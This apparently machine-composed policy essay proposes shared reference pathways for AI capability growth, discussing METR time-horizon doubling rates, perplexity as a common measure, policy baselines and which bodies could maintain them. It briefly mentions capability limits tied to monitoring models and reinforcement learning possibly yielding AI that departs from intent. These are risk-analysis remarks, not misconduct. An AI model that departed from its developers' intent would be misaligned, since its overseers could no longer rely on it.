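The four-month row hardly changes because the horizon grew from February to September almost exactly as that pathway implies. The slow pathway implies a horizon of only 18 hours by September, and the middle one implies 24. The two measurements used different sets of tasks, which weakens this evidence for the fast pathway. The February estimate was also very uncertain, and Cotra warned against taking it literally.

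Starting from September, the four-month pathway ends about 360 times higher than the 12-month one. By comparison, the richest SSP has about seven times the average income of the poorest, and that gap takes until 2100 to develop. With only three AI pathways, the middle and fast ones end 44-fold apart, and running both would show little about what happens in between. Ten pathways would be needed to cover the range with each no more than double the one below.

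At the top of the range, hours of human work stop making sense as a unit. METR counts work as a single long task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. Few tasks of 140 working years would qualify, and nobody could time a person doing one. When METR (2026) enlarged its test set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. On the four-month pathway, the horizon passes 2,000 hours, about a year's work, in mid-2028. After that, milestones such as the automation of nearly all AI research would describe the pathway better than hours.

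Small errors in the doubling time also matter more than large ones in the starting value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A starting value that is off by a factor of 2.3 puts the 2030 result off by the same factor, but shortening the doubling time by 10%, from 4 months to 3.6, raises the result from 280,000 hours to 740,000.

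A constant doubling time is itself a strong assumption. The doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. A pathway in which the doubling time keeps shrinking is therefore at least as well supported by recent evidence as the slow one.

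Ending the pathways sooner would narrow the range between them considerably. By December 2028 the three reach about 190, 580 and 4,300 hours, a 23-fold range instead of a 360-fold one. A set that covered two years and was then replaced would leave out later years, but epidemic modellers have shown that researchers can work with rounds much shorter than two years.

### Perplexity and the search for a common currency

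AI research has no agreed equivalent of radiative forcing, the measure that connects economists' models to climate models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing companies' models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan, under which AI companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

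A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. $L$ is the loss, or log-perplexity. Pachocki's figures are for models that have finished pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. They haven't yet gone through reinforcement learning, in which they learn from feedback to solve problems and act as assistants.

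OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. The ratio between the two rates depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten.

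Broader measures of capability show no such break. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 150 in August 2025 and 158.6 in March 2026, and Lee gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September. That is a rise of about 15 points a year both before and after March.

METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss doesn't measure. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got two years of research gains at once. If so, extending the steep line to 2030 would be a mistake.

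*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes three objections to limits based on loss from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. First, loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on an overall capability index, against 149 for o3, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, Kaplan thinks companies could change their training in ways that raise the loss without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended.

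The second and third objections matter less for a reference pathway, because companies gain nothing by manipulating a number that no rule depends on. The first objection still applies in full. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Two researchers could therefore agree exactly on loss and still be studying very different AI.

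Loss is also hard to compare between companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures it on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the result depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Companies could solve much of this by testing their models on the same unpublished text and reporting loss per character. Even then, loss would be of little use to someone modelling jobs or accidents, because nobody knows how to predict what an AI system can do from its loss.

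General capability scores are closer to what those researchers need, but different indexes give different results. GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Epoch AI's index but the same on Artificial Analysis's. Within Epoch's index, it scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Epoch has found that progress sped up on several measures when reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code.

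AI researchers may have to work without a single common measure. Loss could help connect compute to capabilities, since Kaplan says it predicts how strong a model will be after pretraining. Time horizons are better for connecting capabilities to work and risk, as long as everyone specifies the tasks and the success rate. Radiative forcing in climate research is also imperfect, but it is useful because researchers know what it leaves out.

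### A baseline when policy and progress affect each other

A modeller can add a carbon tax to an SSP without changing the society the SSP describes. AI policy is harder to separate from the pathway, because new rules can slow AI down and faster AI can prompt new rules. If governments stopped all frontier training for six months in 2027 and progress then resumed at its old rate, the time horizon in December 2030 would be 29% lower than without the pause on the pathway where it doubles every 12 months, and 65% lower on the one where it doubles every four months.

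Someone studying the pause can't keep the capability pathway fixed, but can still use it to describe the world without the pause. Each study would have to list the variables that its policy is allowed to change and calculate their values instead of taking them from the pathway. Studies of policies that don't affect the pace of AI, such as retraining programmes, could keep the whole capability pathway.

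By December 2026, a baseline with no AI policy would require a lot of guesswork. A guide for lab staff, listed in METR's *Notes*, covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the voluntary code is one way to meet them. Companies have already written frameworks and hired staff because of these rules. A modeller who removed the laws from the baseline would have to decide how much of that work to remove too. Cheap solar panels cause the same problem for climate baselines.

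Freezing policy at the end of 2026 seems the better choice, although some duties that are already law won't apply until later. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It would be reasonable to include these duties from their scheduled dates and to list them explicitly, since legislators have already moved the dates once.

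American voluntary commitments are harder to model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that AI companies had agreed under a White House accord to establish safety standards and best practices. A promise to set standards gives a modeller nothing specific to enter. The new climate baseline leaves out pledges that governments haven't yet backed with policy, and an AI baseline could likewise leave out the accord until the standards exist and companies follow them.

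Frozen policy is hard to believe on the fast pathway, because governments would have to keep their 2026 laws while AI went from completing week-long tasks to completing tasks longer than a human career. The assumption is acceptable for measuring what one new law would achieve, but it is a poor basis for estimating the total risk of a catastrophe, because warning signs or a serious accident would probably lead to new rules first. The organisers could offer a second version of the fast pathway that specifies how governments react. For example, it could require large developers to have a licence once the time horizon passes 1,000 hours, a threshold this pathway reaches in spring 2028.

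### Data that belong to a few companies

Outsiders can't observe several of the variables in the table. METR had unusual access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is both a commercial and a safety concern, and it would apply equally to a public database for pathways.

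A pathway needs much less information than an evaluator does. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and a single estimate of the speed-up, with a range, would fill the table's speed-up row. Readers would have to take that estimate on trust. Companies also seem more willing to publish once a rival has done so. Pachocki acknowledged that the loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI, and Anthropic released its own curve about two weeks later.

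Organisers could also ask companies for changes since a base date instead of absolute levels, or let them report late. But the field moves fast enough that late figures would be out of date. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2.8.

### When people act on the pathways

AI companies, investors and governments can read an AI pathway and act on it, whereas the atmosphere doesn't respond to climate scenarios. A company might see a fast pathway labelled "reference", conclude that its rivals will reach some milestone by 2028, and speed up its own work. Governments might read the same pathway and slow AI development, which would make the pathway wrong. The nearest precedent is probably Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies planned around it for decades, which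 helped keep the trend going.

Such effects would be very hard to measure, because nobody could observe the same companies without the pathway. The effect on readers' judgment is better understood. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from AI Futures, the group behind AI 2027, names anchoring on one scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of scenario writing. It recommends writing several scenarios and looking for policies that work in many of them.

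Withholding pathways would hardly prevent anchoring, since AI 2027 and similar stories already have many readers. Three growth rates in a table may well anchor people less than one vivid story, especially if none is named "central" or "business as usual". The more serious danger is that regulators might write a pathway's numbers into law. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning would then apply to pathways, because companies would have a reason to shift their efforts to whatever the numbers don't cover.

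### Cheaper ways to get some of the benefit

A reporting template would take almost no work. Each study would begin with half a page listing its assumed time horizon (and the version of the test used to measure it), doubling time, adoption rate, policy cutoff and final year. Assumptions would still differ between studies, but readers could see how, and other modellers would know which numbers to change in a rerun. With such a template, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project might have found out much sooner that some of them were assuming a government slowdown and others weren't.

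Researchers could also map the existing scenario sets onto each other, for example by deciding which British scenario is closest to the OECD's Progress Continues. This is the only option that would help with studies already published. But where a set describes its scenarios only in words or with scores from 1 to 5, the mapping would be a matter of opinion. Researchers would also have to redo the mapping whenever one of the sets changed.

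The most promising low-effort option is a small number of fixed test cases, each describing a level of AI without saying when it will arrive. One might specify AI with a 200-hour time horizon, used in 20% of working hours, under the laws of December 2026. METR has tried something like this, in an exercise it described in March 2026. Its researchers spent two hours pretending to have AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours.

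Test cases avoid much of the problem caused by the pathways' wide range. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, AI would reach 200 hours around June 2027 on the four-month pathway, January 2028 on the seven-month one and January 2029 on the 12-month one. The four-month and 12-month pathways are 360-fold apart in 2030, but they reach this test case only about 19 months apart. Climate researchers do something similar when they compare studies at 2°C of warming, regardless of the year it occurs.

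Working through a concrete case can also expose gaps in a policy. When AI Futures tried to write a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, its writers realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist, so they wrote in a crash programme to develop it. If advocates of competing policies all worked through the same case, it would be easier to see which proposals left a given problem unsolved.

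A test case doesn't work for questions that depend on timing. A retraining programme that takes two years to set up might be ready if 200-hour AI arrives in 2029, but would be too late if it arrives in 2027. Studies of such questions still need a pathway, though most studies of what a given level of AI could do probably don't.

### Version numbers and reasons to update

METR already manages its time horizons much as the organisers of a pathway set would have to manage pathways. It numbers the versions of its test and keeps a dated log of changes. In March 2026 it logged a correction to a mistake that had affected earlier measurements. A study that cited only "METR's time horizon" for that spring might have used figures from before or after the correction.

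A pathway set could have a two-part version number, such as 1.2. The first part would change when the definitions or structure changed, and the second when only the data changed. Organisers would keep old versions online. At each update, they would also run one small model on both the old and new versions so that users could see how much of a change in results came from the inputs.

A review every six months would be a sensible default. Some events should prompt an earlier one:

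- The measured time horizon is more than one doubling away from a pathway for two new AI systems in a row.
- Evaluators find that their test no longer works in the range the pathways cover.
- Legislators repeal, postpone or add a law that matters to the baseline.
- Someone finds an error in a source.

If the set had started in February 2026, the first rule would probably have flagged the 12-month pathway by September, when that pathway implied 18 hours but the measured figure was about 40. The rule requires two systems because one estimate can be very noisy. Without that condition, the organisers might revise the set after every unusual result, and no two studies would use the same version.

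Updating the pathways can also hide their failures. If the organisers restart the slow pathway from the latest measurement every six months, it will always look plausible, even if AI has progressed faster than it projected every time. They should therefore publish a record of how each pathway in each version compared with later measurements. After a few updates, readers could judge whether the slow pathway was still worth including.

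### Who could run it

The International AI Safety Report is the most widely recognised of the existing bodies. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit to synthesise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how to manage its risks. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) calls it the best evidence synthesis available for AI policy but argues against giving it more to do, because writing it already takes more than a hundred people many months. Updating a set of pathways every quarter would also be very different work from writing the report.

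The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their mandate is to assess existing research in an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. Building new scenarios doesn't fit that mandate well either. Bommasani thought President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might jeopardize the panel's role. Most of the companies with the data are American, and they may have little reason to cooperate with a panel that their government opposes.

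Bommasani prefers NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, as the host for work on scientific consensus. NeurIPS could host yearly comparisons of models on common inputs, but it relies heavily on AI industry funding, and a yearly conference isn't set up to maintain data. The OECD has staff, government members and its own scenario set, but China isn't a member. METR and Epoch AI already produce much of the necessary data, though METR's work at Anthropic shows how far an evaluator depends on the company it is studying.

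None of these bodies would have to do everything. The IPCC left a consortium of modellers to build the scenarios, but gave them a guaranteed user and a deadline. For AI, a small consortium could maintain the pathways using measurements from evaluators, and the International AI Safety Report could commit to using a particular version in each edition. The consortium could also copy how the IPCC handles disagreement. According to Bommasani, when IPCC authors can't agree, their reports describe the uncertainty in standard terms and may set out the competing interpretations. An AI consortium whose members couldn't agree on a doubling time should publish the rival values instead of averaging them.

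Such a consortium would need paid staff from the start. Volunteers already struggle to maintain the climate scenarios, which change every few years, and the AI figures would need checking every quarter.
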